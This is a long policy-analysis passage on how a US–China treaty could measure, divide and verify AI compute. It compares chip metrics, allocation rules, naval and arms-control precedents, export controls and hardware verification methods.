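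The B300 is an exception. It runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its TPP is 36,000 at 8 bits and 54,000 at 4, and the higher figure is the legal one. IFP argued in December 2025 that this made TPP misleading for comparing chip generations, since developers were not yet using the 4-bit speed to train large models. If a larger American total led to a larger American cut, Beijing would want to count each American B300 at 54,000 and Washington would want 36,000. Measuring every chip's speed at 8 bits would settle the argument for now, but it would leave some of the B300's capability uncounted if developers learn to use the 4-bit speed.

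The Biden administration chose TPP as the unit for dividing compute between countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have allowed many countries a standard allocation of 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. This shows that officials can write a national limit in TPP, though not that two rivals would accept the unit, because one government set the limits for others. American companies applying to export AI chips also have to tell the Bureau the total TPP of the chips they want to ship.

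### Building just under a limit

The export controls also show that designers may keep a chip just below a threshold. Restrictions on data-centre chips start at a TPP of 2,400, depending on the chip's design, and the H20 has a TPP of 2,368.

A limit on TPP alone would encourage designers to make small chips that each fall below it, and customers to buy more of them. The American rules therefore include performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is controlled if its density is 3.2 or higher. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 is exempt from this rule only if it has more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. That is a very large chip, so the designer has to use a lot of expensive silicon for a slow product. Nvidia could do this with the H20 because it was slowing down a large chip that it already made.

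Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from these limits if their designers do not market them for data centres. That exemption would be risky in a treaty because two governments would argue about what a manufacturer had intended.

A more serious difficulty is that some limits exist only in software. In 2023, Nvidia marketed equipment that connected 256 Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) into one fast group, but it now markets the same switches for groups of eight. IFP speculates that Nvidia disabled the larger groups in firmware, the device's built-in software, and that Chinese companies might be able to restore them. Whether or not that is right, an owner can lift a software limit without buying anything, so inspectors would have to test what the hardware can do with such limits removed.

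The American definition uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its own literature. This works while manufacturers want to advertise high speeds, but an agreement that counted speed against a national limit would give them reason to understate it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves towards independent checking by requiring an outside laboratory to choose and test a sample of chips before each shipment to China. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, so China would presumably want a jointly run one, or a second laboratory of its own.

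A cruder test that needs less trust is for an inspector to measure a chip's area and multiply it by the number of transistors its manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. This gives the maximum number of transistors, and the true count may be much lower. Under the American rules, a manufacturer can often treat a chip as uncontrolled if this estimate is below 30 billion. A treaty could use the same estimate to pick out chips whose declared speed looks too low for their size, although it would not give the speed itself.

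### Memory bandwidth

The two countries' stocks look most nearly equal when counted in bandwidth, because the H20 scores well and the 910C comes close to an H100. Bandwidth suits an agreement that limits how many copies of a model a country can run, but is less suitable for one that limits training.

An inspector could measure bandwidth with a program that reads a chip's memory as fast as possible. She could also open a sample of the chips and count the stacks of high-bandwidth memory. An H100 has five, an H200 has six and a B300 has eight. The stacks differ in speed, so the count can help check the measured bandwidth but can't replace the measurement.

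A limit on bandwidth alone would lead designers to build chips with fast arithmetic and slow memory, the opposite of the H20. The 2026 American rule avoids this by limiting both. A chip qualifies for case-by-case approval for China only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 passes, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second, and the B300 fails both tests. A chip about a third faster than the H200 could still meet both limits, but Nvidia cannot design a new one to qualify, because the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted case-by-case approval to chips that were on sale in the United States when it published the rule. An arms agreement could include a similar restriction. Each new model would then need a fresh decision, so designers would gain little by building chips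 just under the limits.

### Megawatts and money

A great advantage of counting electricity use is that outsiders can see some of it, and inspectors could meter the supply without looking at anyone's code. But metering would not show whether AI chips or other computers used the power, and it would miss chips stored in a warehouse because they draw none.

Counting in megawatts also makes Chinese compute look larger than its speed would suggest. A B300 server draws at most 15.1 kilowatts, or about 0.83 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent at 8 bits. IFP estimates that the best Blackwell servers (the B300's generation) do 2.5 times as much processing per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs. That implies the Huawei system draws about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's Horinger data centre give the same result. A cap of 100 megawatts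 would allow about 120,000 H100-equivalents of B300s but only 48,000 of 910Cs, so an equal limit in megawatts would allow more compute to the side with the more efficient chips. Designers would respond by making chips that do more per watt, as they are already trying to do.

Money is the weakest unit because prices reflect things unrelated to computing, such as smugglers' margins, Chinese subsidies and Washington's 25% charge on H200s bound for China. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in mid-2025, or $31,000 each. By that measure, an H20 at $11,500 would count as about 0.37 of an H100, which matches neither its arithmetic speed nor its memory. A 910C costs nearly nine-tenths as much as an H200, going by IFP's comparison, but has three-quarters of its speed, so counting spending would overstate China's stock. Inspectors would also have to audit invoices, and a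 government could get under a limit by ordering its manufacturers to lower their prices.

### Networks of weak chips

All these totals count ten chips, each with a tenth of an H100's speed, as one H100. In practice the ten chips are worth less, because passing data between them causes delays.

How much output chips lose to a poor network depends on the task. IFP reports Nvidia's finding that H200s running a very large model with quick responses lost a factor of 3.5 in useful output per chip when the group grew from 8 to 64 chips over a poor network. Nvidia advertises a 30-fold advantage for Blackwell over the H200, but this falls to fivefold when the model can answer more slowly. Most training does not need such large, tightly connected groups.

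A training cluster built from weaker chips needs more networking because it takes more chips to match a stronger cluster. IFP puts servers at 71% of the cost of a B300 training cluster, networking at 19% and energy at 10%, and assumes that networking costs about the same for each chip attached, whatever its type. Matching the cluster with H200s takes 2.25 chips for each B300, which raises networking from 19% to 43% of the original cluster's cost. That increase explains about half of the 50% premium that IFP estimates for H200s. Matching it with H20s takes 15 chips for each B300, so on the same assumption the networking alone would cost nearly three times as much as the whole B300 cluster.

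Huawei's CloudMatrix joins several hundred 910Cs into one system. Adding up the chips' speeds makes it equivalent to about 290 H100s, but IFP says that Huawei's software malfunctions often, particularly in large clusters, so its real output is probably lower. China could reasonably ask for such a system to count as less. But an owner can improve a network or fix software much more easily than it can replace chips, and if chips on a bad network counted as less, inspectors would have to check the cables constantly. It seems safer to count every chip at its full tested speed and limit connections separately. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the agreement's technical body cap the bandwidth between chips, partly so that a cluster approved for running models could not be used to train them.

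### MIRI's covered cluster

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 15,840. Its main use is to decide which clusters need monitoring. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips that adds up to more than 16 H100-equivalents and meets at least one of three conditions:

- the chips are in the same place;
- the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total;
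- the chips are networked to work on the same tasks.

The second condition is meant to exempt ordinary people, whose internet connections are slower than the speed it sets. That speed is still slow for a data centre, at about a thousandth of the rate at which one H100 reads its own memory. The third condition covers people who link separate small clusters over even slower connections.

Two standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would total exactly 16 chips and would not be monitored. Adding a third would bring all three under monitoring. The threshold of 16 is a compromise that takes the training limits into account. Sixteen H100s working at half their maximum 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring of training begins, and two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. Few individuals own that much hardware. A lower threshold would be safer, and Scher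 and colleagues allow for a later reduction to eight, but they expect clusters of fewer than 100 H100s to be quite difficult to find.

For newer chips the definition has a gap. The two measures in it agree for an H100 but not for a B300, which counts as 2.3 by speed and 3.4 by TPP. An owner could keep seven B300s unmonitored on the first reading and four on the second. (A full server of eight is over the limit either way.)

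The draft's limit is also lenient for H20s. An owner could keep 107 of them with a combined TPP just below the limit of 253,440. They would be no better than 16 H100s for training, and probably worse because of the networking, but they would have the memory bandwidth of about 126 H100s for running a model. Scher and colleagues considered memory and decided that operations per second mattered more, which is right for a treaty whose main purpose is to stop large training runs. If the parties also feared what someone could do with thousands of copies of an existing model, they would need a second threshold, set in memory bandwidth.

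Under the draft, broken chips count as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. Under the Biden administration's country allocations, by contrast, chips that had failed or been lost no longer counted. The draft's stricter rule is better between rivals, because a government that had hidden chips would say they were lost.

### A fixed value for each chip

The parties could avoid many of these arguments by attaching a list to the agreement that gives every chip model one value for speed and one for memory, based on laboratory tests. Inspectors would then only have to identify each chip's model and count. Any fixed value is partly inaccurate, but New START, the American–Russian treaty of 2010, shows how such values can work. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry as many as twenty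 nuclear cruise missiles.

The rule left the bombs and cruise missiles stored near the bombers' bases out of the count. Negotiators could accept this because bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime, so an inspector who counted the weapons on board would have found none. Bombers are also slow, and loading them takes long enough that the other side might notice.

A list of chip values would hide the B300's extra speed at 4 bits and the faults in Huawei's software. The bomber comparison is less reassuring here, because a developer could start using 4-bit arithmetic overnight without anyone outside the building seeing it. The values would therefore need a review date. Governments have changed such units before. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to replace its formula for computer performance (Bureau of Industry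 and Security, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). In October 2023 the United States rewrote its thresholds for AI chips, a year after first issuing them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It could do that alone, but under a treaty the country whose chips were about to rise in value would have to agree.

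## How can limits be divided between a large and a small holder?

With a list of chip values, the parties could easily add up their stocks. Deciding how much each may keep is harder, because every obvious rule favours one side. An equal percentage cut preserves the large holder's lead. An equal ceiling makes the large holder do nearly all the cutting, and taking the same amount from each can leave the small holder with little or nothing. MIRI's draft and Plan A mostly limit what a country may train, or how capable its models may be, and apply the same limit to everyone. That is probably the better place to start, but a country with five times the compute can still run five times as many copies of a permitted model.

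### Six rules for Countries A and B

Country A has 10 million units of compute in 5 million chips, and Country B has 2 million units in 4 million chips. The table shows what each would keep under six rules if inspectors had found every chip. For the population rule, B has four times as many people as A, roughly the ratio between China and the United States, and the two countries share 6 million units, the total that a 50% cut would leave.

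| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | A's change | B's change | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut by 50% | 5 million | 1 million | −50% | −50% | 5 to 1 |
| Both cut by 1 million units | 9 million | 1 million | −10% | −50% | 9 to 1 |
| Both limited to 2 million units | 2 million | 2 million | −80% | none | 1 to 1 |
| Ratio of 5 to 3, B unchanged | 3.33 million | 2 million | −67% | none | 5 to 3 |
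| Both keep 2 million chips | 4 million | 1 million | −60% | −50% | 4 to 1 |
| Equal compute per person | 1.2 million | 4.8 million | −88% | +140% | 1 to 4 |

The best argument for an equal percentage cut is that neither government has to explain why it gave up a larger share than its rival. Nobody has to judge how much compute each country ought to have, either. If A has 10 million units and B has 2 million, halving both stocks preserves A's fivefold lead but shrinks the gap from 8 million units to 4 million. B may care more about the gap than the ratio if it fears how many more AI hackers or researchers A could run.

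B can object that the cut locks in its inferiority, and that it is less equal than it looks if both countries need a fixed amount of compute for ordinary services. Suppose each needs 800,000 units to keep its hospitals, banks and offices running. Before the cut, A has 9.2 million units to spare and B has 1.2 million. Afterwards, A has 4.2 million and B has 200,000, so A's advantage in spare compute rises from about 8:1 to 21:1.

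If A has 10 million units of compute and B has 2 million, taking a million from each leaves the absolute gap unchanged at 8 million. But A loses a tenth of its compute while B loses half, and a second round would leave A with 8 million units and B with none. The rule suits little beyond a small opening gesture in which the amounts are trivial for both sides.

An equal ceiling is easy to defend in public because both countries end up with the same limit, but A would object that it has to do all the cutting. Hidden chips also matter more under a low ceiling. If inspectors found 98.5% of A's chips, A could hide 150,000 units, which is 1.5% of its present stock but 7.5% of a 2-million-unit ceiling. So the more A has to cut, the more thoroughly B will want to inspect it.

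The parties could set a higher ceiling of 6 million units each. A would then cut its stock by 40%, and B could triple its own. If B did so, the two countries would together have 12 million units, as many as before the agreement.

A fixed ratio lets the parties choose any point between parity and the present balance. At 5 to 3, with B's stock unchanged, A keeps a lead but loses two-thirds of its compute. At 5 to 2, A keeps 5 million units, as it would after a 50% cut, but B loses nothing. This flexibility is the rule's main advantage but also a weakness, because no principle makes 5 to 3 fairer than 5 to 2, so only bargaining power can settle the choice. B's government would also have to sign a document that states its inferior rank in figures, whereas a percentage cut would leave B just as far behind without putting that rank in writing.

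An equal limit of 2 million chips per side would be easy to check, but it would leave A with four times the compute. Both countries would also scrap their weakest chips first, so the real cuts would be smaller than the table shows.

Dividing compute by population would reverse the ranking. Supporters of a similar rule for greenhouse gases argue that each person has an equal claim to the atmosphere, and the same argument could apply to the benefits of AI. But the rule makes little sense for a security agreement between rivals. A would have to shut down seven-eighths of its compute while B acquired another 2.8 million units. If the rule applied worldwide, the United States would be entitled to about 4% of the total. Governments could more easily divide the benefits by population than the chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, other countries that join the plan get access to the AI models,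 a share of the wealth they generate and data centres on their own territory.

A graduated cut, built like an income tax, might be easier for both sides to defend than any of the six. Suppose each country keeps its first million units and gives up half the rest. A would keep 5.5 million and B 1.5 million, so A would lose 45% of its compute and B 25%, and the ratio would fall to a little under 4 to 1. The same formula applies to everyone, the agreement doesn't rank the parties, and a small holder keeps enough for its basic services. Negotiators would argue about the size of the exemption. If it rose to 2 million units, B would lose nothing and A would keep 6 million.

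At the end of 2025, the named American companies owned 15.7 million H100-equivalents and China had about 1.78 million, including the median estimate of smuggled chips. An equal ceiling at China's level would take away 89% of the American side's compute, and a 5 to 3 ratio with China's stock unchanged would take away 81%. If each side gave up a million H100-equivalents, the ratio would go from about 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1.

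### The Washington Naval Treaty

The best-known unequal limit is in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, between the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Article IV allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had proposed starting from the navies' existing strength, so the 5 to 5 to 3 ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan roughly matched the fleets they already had or were building. All three still had to make deep cuts, and Scher and colleagues note that the treaty obliged its parties to scrap dozens of capital ships, which it listed by name.

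Japan's naval staff had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading the delegation's instructions from Tokyo and knew that Japan would settle for 60%, so Hughes held firm. In return, the United States and Britain agreed under Article XIX not to add to their fortifications and naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without stronger bases there, they would have struggled to fight near Japan, so a smaller Japanese fleet could still dominate its home waters. B might similarly accept a lower ceiling on compute in exchange for another concession, such as an end to export controls.

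Many Japanese officers resented the ratio from the start. In talks in 1934, Japan demanded the equal-ceiling rule, a common upper limit for the largest navies, and the United States and Britain refused. That December Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The ratio was not the only cause. By then Japan had occupied Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations, and its government was falling under military influence. Still, a smaller power may tolerate a ratio while it cannot afford to build more, and turn against it once it can.

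Another drawback of plain tonnage limits was that the navies competed to build cruisers, because the treaty capped the size of each one but not the number. This continued until a further treaty limited cruisers in 1930. A compute agreement that limited only data-centre chips would give the parties the same reason to invest in whatever it left out.

### The INF and CFE treaties

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The limit was zero for both countries, so the Soviet Union, as the larger holder, had to destroy 1,846 missiles, more than twice the 846 that the United States destroyed.

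The INF Treaty is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants A to cut more than B, but a weaker one than it looks from the missile counts alone. Both governments kept thousands of longer-range nuclear weapons, so neither risked its security by signing. The treaty also removed American missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory within minutes, and Soviet leaders may well have valued this more than the thousand extra missiles they gave up. And it eliminated a whole class of missiles, while nobody proposes to eliminate AI chips. The treaty is more like a ban on large training runs, where both sides give up a whole category of activity and the side that has done more of it gives up more.

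The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, set equal ceilings well above zero. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could each keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Warsaw Pact had many more tanks and guns than NATO, so it had to destroy more. No single country could hold more than about a third of the two alliances' combined total, or 13,300 tanks.

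Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply. NATO governments complained, but the transfers broke no rule. A country could do the same with chips by shipping them to a state outside the agreement before the baseline date, unless the limits also covered chips it owned abroad.

The CFE ceilings also depended on two alliances that soon changed. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and most of its members eventually joined NATO, so the equal ceilings no longer balanced two sides. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. The United States and China could avoid this problem by accepting separate national ceilings. If each shared a ceiling with its allies, the agreement would need a rule for when a country with large data centres changes sides.

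### MIRI's training thresholds

In their draft, Scher and colleagues limit the number of operations that go into a single model, whoever trains it, rather than dividing chip stocks. They compare this with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited each American and Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons, regardless of how many warheads either country had.

The draft would at first require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. It would also prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that predates the agreement. This limit is lower because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Governments cannot recall the many that anyone can download, but they could prevent developers from using large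 amounts of compute to improve them. Inspectors would count either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, to stop developers from understating a run by using lower precision.

Before starting a run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The smaller holder would therefore have an equal veto over the larger one's training.

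These limits are so low that the size of a country's chip stock hardly affects whether it can reach them. At half their 8-bit speed, all of B's chips together would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight minutes, and all of A's in under two. No developer could in practice spread one run across a whole country, but either side could train the largest permitted model with a tiny part of its stock.

A therefore loses more. Suppose its largest model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and B's took 10²⁵. A could then use at most a hundredth as much compute for its next model, and B a tenth as much. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Some of that lead would survive for a while, because American companies could keep running the models they had already trained.

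A would also keep its advantage in quantity. It could run five times as many copies of a model as B and do more training runs below the monitoring threshold. The draft deals with quantity only briefly. The Executive Council could cap yearly chip production to stop a country from building up chips and then leaving the agreement. The cap would allow for replacing old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications", but the draft has no formula for dividing it between countries. If each country could only replace the chips it had, the fivefold gap would remain.

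Every new decision of the Executive Council requires the consent of both the United States and China, so there is no production cap if they cannot agree how to divide it. This favours the country that makes more chips. However, the draft includes a presumption that chip sales between members will be approved, so B could buy from A's manufacturers. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's unanimous approval, which B could not count on.

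### Plan A's capability ceiling

Plan A's main limit is on what models can do. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would raise this shared limit until the mid-2030s, then pause at roughly the level of the most gifted humans. Companies in both countries could train models up to the limit, and everyone in the world could use them.

The leading country also loses more under this rule. In the scenario of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement, so the leader gives up the chance to reach it first. According to Scott Alexander, one reason China might consent is that it is currently losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

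Critics have attacked the same feature. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that even if both sides fear uncontrolled AI, they must still settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the capability thresholds and how they divide the gains. He thinks Plan A avoids this bargaining by giving China much of what it would want. The objection has some force, and it applies to MIRI's thresholds too. Any limit that ignores how much hardware each country holds takes the most from the country whose larger stock gave it an advantage, and calling the limit equal will not persuade that country that it is fair. Whether the United States would still accept such terms depends on what it expects to happen without them.

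A capability ceiling also has a practical disadvantage. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capability than compute, because capability is what makes a model dangerous. They chose compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. Inspectors can estimate the compute for a planned run in advance, but a developer could pass a capability ceiling by accident. Two governments could also disagree about whether a finished model had passed it, especially if the model belonged to one of them.

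An equal ceiling on capability doesn't guarantee that A and B will have equally capable models, either. If the governments raised it faster than B could train better models, A would reach each new level first. If they raised it at B's pace, A would have to leave some of its capacity unused. And since the ceiling doesn't limit the number of copies of a model, Plan A needs its separate system of compute permits. Deciding how to distribute those permits initially would raise all the questions in the table again.

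### America's 50% rule

The United States has already imposed a ratio on China's chip purchases without negotiating it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 export rule, sales of the H200 and similar chips to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The exporter counts American deliveries from the model's launch to the date of the licence application. The rule's introduction describes the limit as 50% of the product shipped, while the binding text compares total TPP. The two measures are equivalent for a single model because all its chips have the same TPP.

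This 2 to 1 ratio applies only to particular chips and does not indicate the overall balance between the countries. American buyers turned to the more powerful Blackwell chips in early 2025, so their cumulative purchases of H200s have nearly stopped growing. The Chinese allowance has nearly stopped growing with them, while the American stock continues to expand. A rule that applied the same 50% to every new chip would instead let China buy half as many of each as American buyers do.

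CNAS estimated the allowance by assuming that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s and that 85% of them went to American customers. The allowance would be half of those American sales, or 850,000 chips. Including a similar chip from the American company AMD raises this to about 890,000 H200-equivalents, or 2.3 million if Washington approved every chip that met the technical limits. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, repeats CNAS's figure of about 900,000, so it is not an independent estimate. IAPS expected the allowance to rise by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off.

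An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so 890,000 H200s would have raised China's stock at the end of 2025 from 1.78 million H100-equivalents to 2.67 million. The ratio of American to Chinese stock would have fallen from about 9 to about 6, before counting new American purchases. With 2.3 million H200s, the ratio would have fallen below 4.

Unlike a negotiated ratio, the rule does not restrict the United States, and Washington can change it at any time. The Bureau can also do little to enforce its conditions once the chips are in China. IAPS points out that an H200 has no kill switch, and that losing the right to buy more chips may not deter a customer that has already bought hundreds of thousands.

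China has not used its full allowance. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That would be around 80,000 chips if all were H200s, at the price of about $30,000 each implied by IAPS's estimate of the revenue from Washington's 25% charge. Another 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing restricts imports to encourage its companies to buy Chinese processors. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Three days later, The Straits Times reported, Bessent said that there had been few Chinese orders and attributed this to China's efforts to develop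 its own chips. So China's policy probably held down its purchases more than the 50% limit did. A small holder may buy less than an export ratio allows because it prefers to build its own industry.

The Commerce Department has set a fixed threshold for compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China or other restricted countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Officials can approve larger amounts case by case. If the threshold were a hard limit, it would shrink every year relative to the American stock, because it stays the same however many chips American companies buy.

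### A target for total compute

In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace propose replacing the 50% rule with a target ratio of total American to total Chinese compute. They estimate the present American advantage at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 and suggest aiming for 8 or 9 to 1. Washington would approve only chips no better than those China can already make in quantity, and would limit the number sold to keep the ratio near the target. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version, in which the United States would stop sales whenever its advantage fell below 10 to 1 and allow them again when it recovered.

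The amount China could buy under these targets depends heavily on how many chips have already been smuggled in. The next table divides the named American companies' 15.7 million H100-equivalents by each target and subtracts China's stock under three of Epoch AI's estimates.

| China's stock | Room for sales at 8 to 1 | At 9 to 1 | At 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 million (no smuggling) | 840,000 | 620,000 | 450,000 |
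| 1.41 million (low estimate) | 550,000 | 330,000 | 160,000 |
| 1.78 million (median) | 180,000 | none | none |

Under a 9 to 1 target, officials could approve 620,000 H100-equivalents if they ignored smuggling, but none if they accepted the median estimate of it. The number they could approve also depends on uncertain estimates of Chinese production. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000.

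Moolenaar wants American intelligence agencies to estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies are not set up for such commercial work, and that one wrong estimate would permit or block a year of orders. Because chips last for several years, the effects would continue after the estimate was corrected. Phillips-Robins and Tan advise policymakers to decide in advance whether they would rather err by selling too many chips or too few.

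The proposal sets no ceiling on total compute, which weakens it as a model for a treaty. Under an 8 to 1 rule, China's allowance grows by one unit for every eight that American companies add, so both countries can build as fast as they like without changing the ratio. The Washington Naval Treaty restrained its parties because it fixed the tonnage as well as the ratio. A compute treaty could do the same, and mutual inspections would give better figures on each country's stock than spying would. But China would gain from under-reporting its stock if a low figure entitled it to buy more American chips.

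## How long would it take each side to retrofit its chips?

A limit on one country's compute is of little use to the other until inspectors can check the chips already running. Inspectors could probably reach the largest data centres within weeks, but it would take years to install equipment that shows what millions of chips are doing without an inspector present, because engineers have yet to build most of it. The two sides would also progress at different speeds, since a country with weak chips or scattered sites has to do more work to monitor the same amount of compute.

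### The methods, from inspectors to new chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the American research institute RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices that engineers attach outside the chips, namely taps on network cables and sensors for things like electricity use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

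Only the taps and sensors are true retrofits. Chips with weak built-in security may need replacing before the on-chip layer can work. The layers that rely on people need no new equipment and could start at once, but their success depends on how many insiders know about a violation and how loyal they are.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), requiring research, and speculative. The table lists the main methods roughly in that order. Its downtimes are inferred from the work involved, because nobody has yet retrofitted a large data centre this way.

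| Method | What it treats | Who must cooperate | Likely downtime | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, seals and meters | The site | Owner and host government | Almost none | Deployable now |
| Firmware updates | The chip | Manufacturer and owner | A restart | Near-term for location checks |
| Devices on network links | The site's outside connections | Owner and both governments | A short loss of connection | Published design, no hardware demonstration |
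| Tamper-evident enclosures | A chip, server or rack | Owner, server maker and both governments | Hours or days for each server | Requires research |
| Mechanisms in new chips | New chips only | Chip designers and manufacturers | None, but owners must replace old chips | Requires research, then years of production |

Inspectors can count chips, put seals on racks and install cameras and electricity meters. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites, according to Scher and colleagues. The meters show roughly how heavily the chips are being used, but not what they are being used for. Software that combines power readings with other signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has tested it systematically against an owner who is trying to disguise the work.

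If inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, MIRI's draft requires the owner to switch them off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. This method is crude, but it works on every model of chip from the first day. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the last resort that makes the rest of the system dependable, since an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point.

A firmware update could let a chip prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within a millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. An owner can update thousands of chips at once over a network, so the number of chips hardly affects the schedule. But the H100's existing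 security features were designed to protect cloud customers' data and do not stop an owner from physically tampering with the chip.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a short digital fingerprint of all the data that passes. The inspectors keep the fingerprints and the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random, and the owner has to show at a secure facility that the matching data came from declared work. If the owner has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, whatever the size of the site. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

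The device is for retrofitting sites with around 100,000 chips or more. It would not detect a secret training run, only make it hard to get the results out of the building, and inspectors would still have to make sure that there was no other way out. Even then, an owner could hide information in small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in the worst case a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration unit in a few months. So far they have a software simulation that handles about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. (Other engineers have built some of the components to run at full speed.)

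Fitting slower cables between servers is a simpler change and would enforce the bandwidth limits in MIRI's draft. Ansari thinks such limits are possible in the near term if engineers impose them from outside the chip. The limits may not prevent large training runs for long, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes enclosures that protect a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of chips or a whole rack from tampering. Some only let an inspector see that someone has opened them, while others disable the chip. All of them have to let out a lot of heat. The more ambitious design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also puts a second processor inside the enclosure to sign records of the chip's activity. Tampering would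 make both processors erase their secret keys, and could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

The retrofit would take longer if the enclosures had to be more secure. The designers of the more ambitious version think that meeting a high standard of physical security could take several years. Ansari argues that an agreement between states only needs enclosures that show evidence of tampering. A government laboratory can take apart a few chips, but doing the same to thousands would be far too expensive and would give inspectors many chances to notice. If that is right, the parties could accept a simpler enclosure and start sooner. The number of enclosures also depends on their size. Country A would need 5 million if each chip had its own, but only 625,000 if each enclosure surrounded a server of eight chips.

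Building the mechanism into new chips would be the neatest solution. For example, designers could add thousands of tiny circuits that stop the chip unless it receives a fresh licence. Ansari reports that 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has a working prototype. This approach would also help with legacy chips only if their owners replaced them with the new ones.

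### How long is the preparation?

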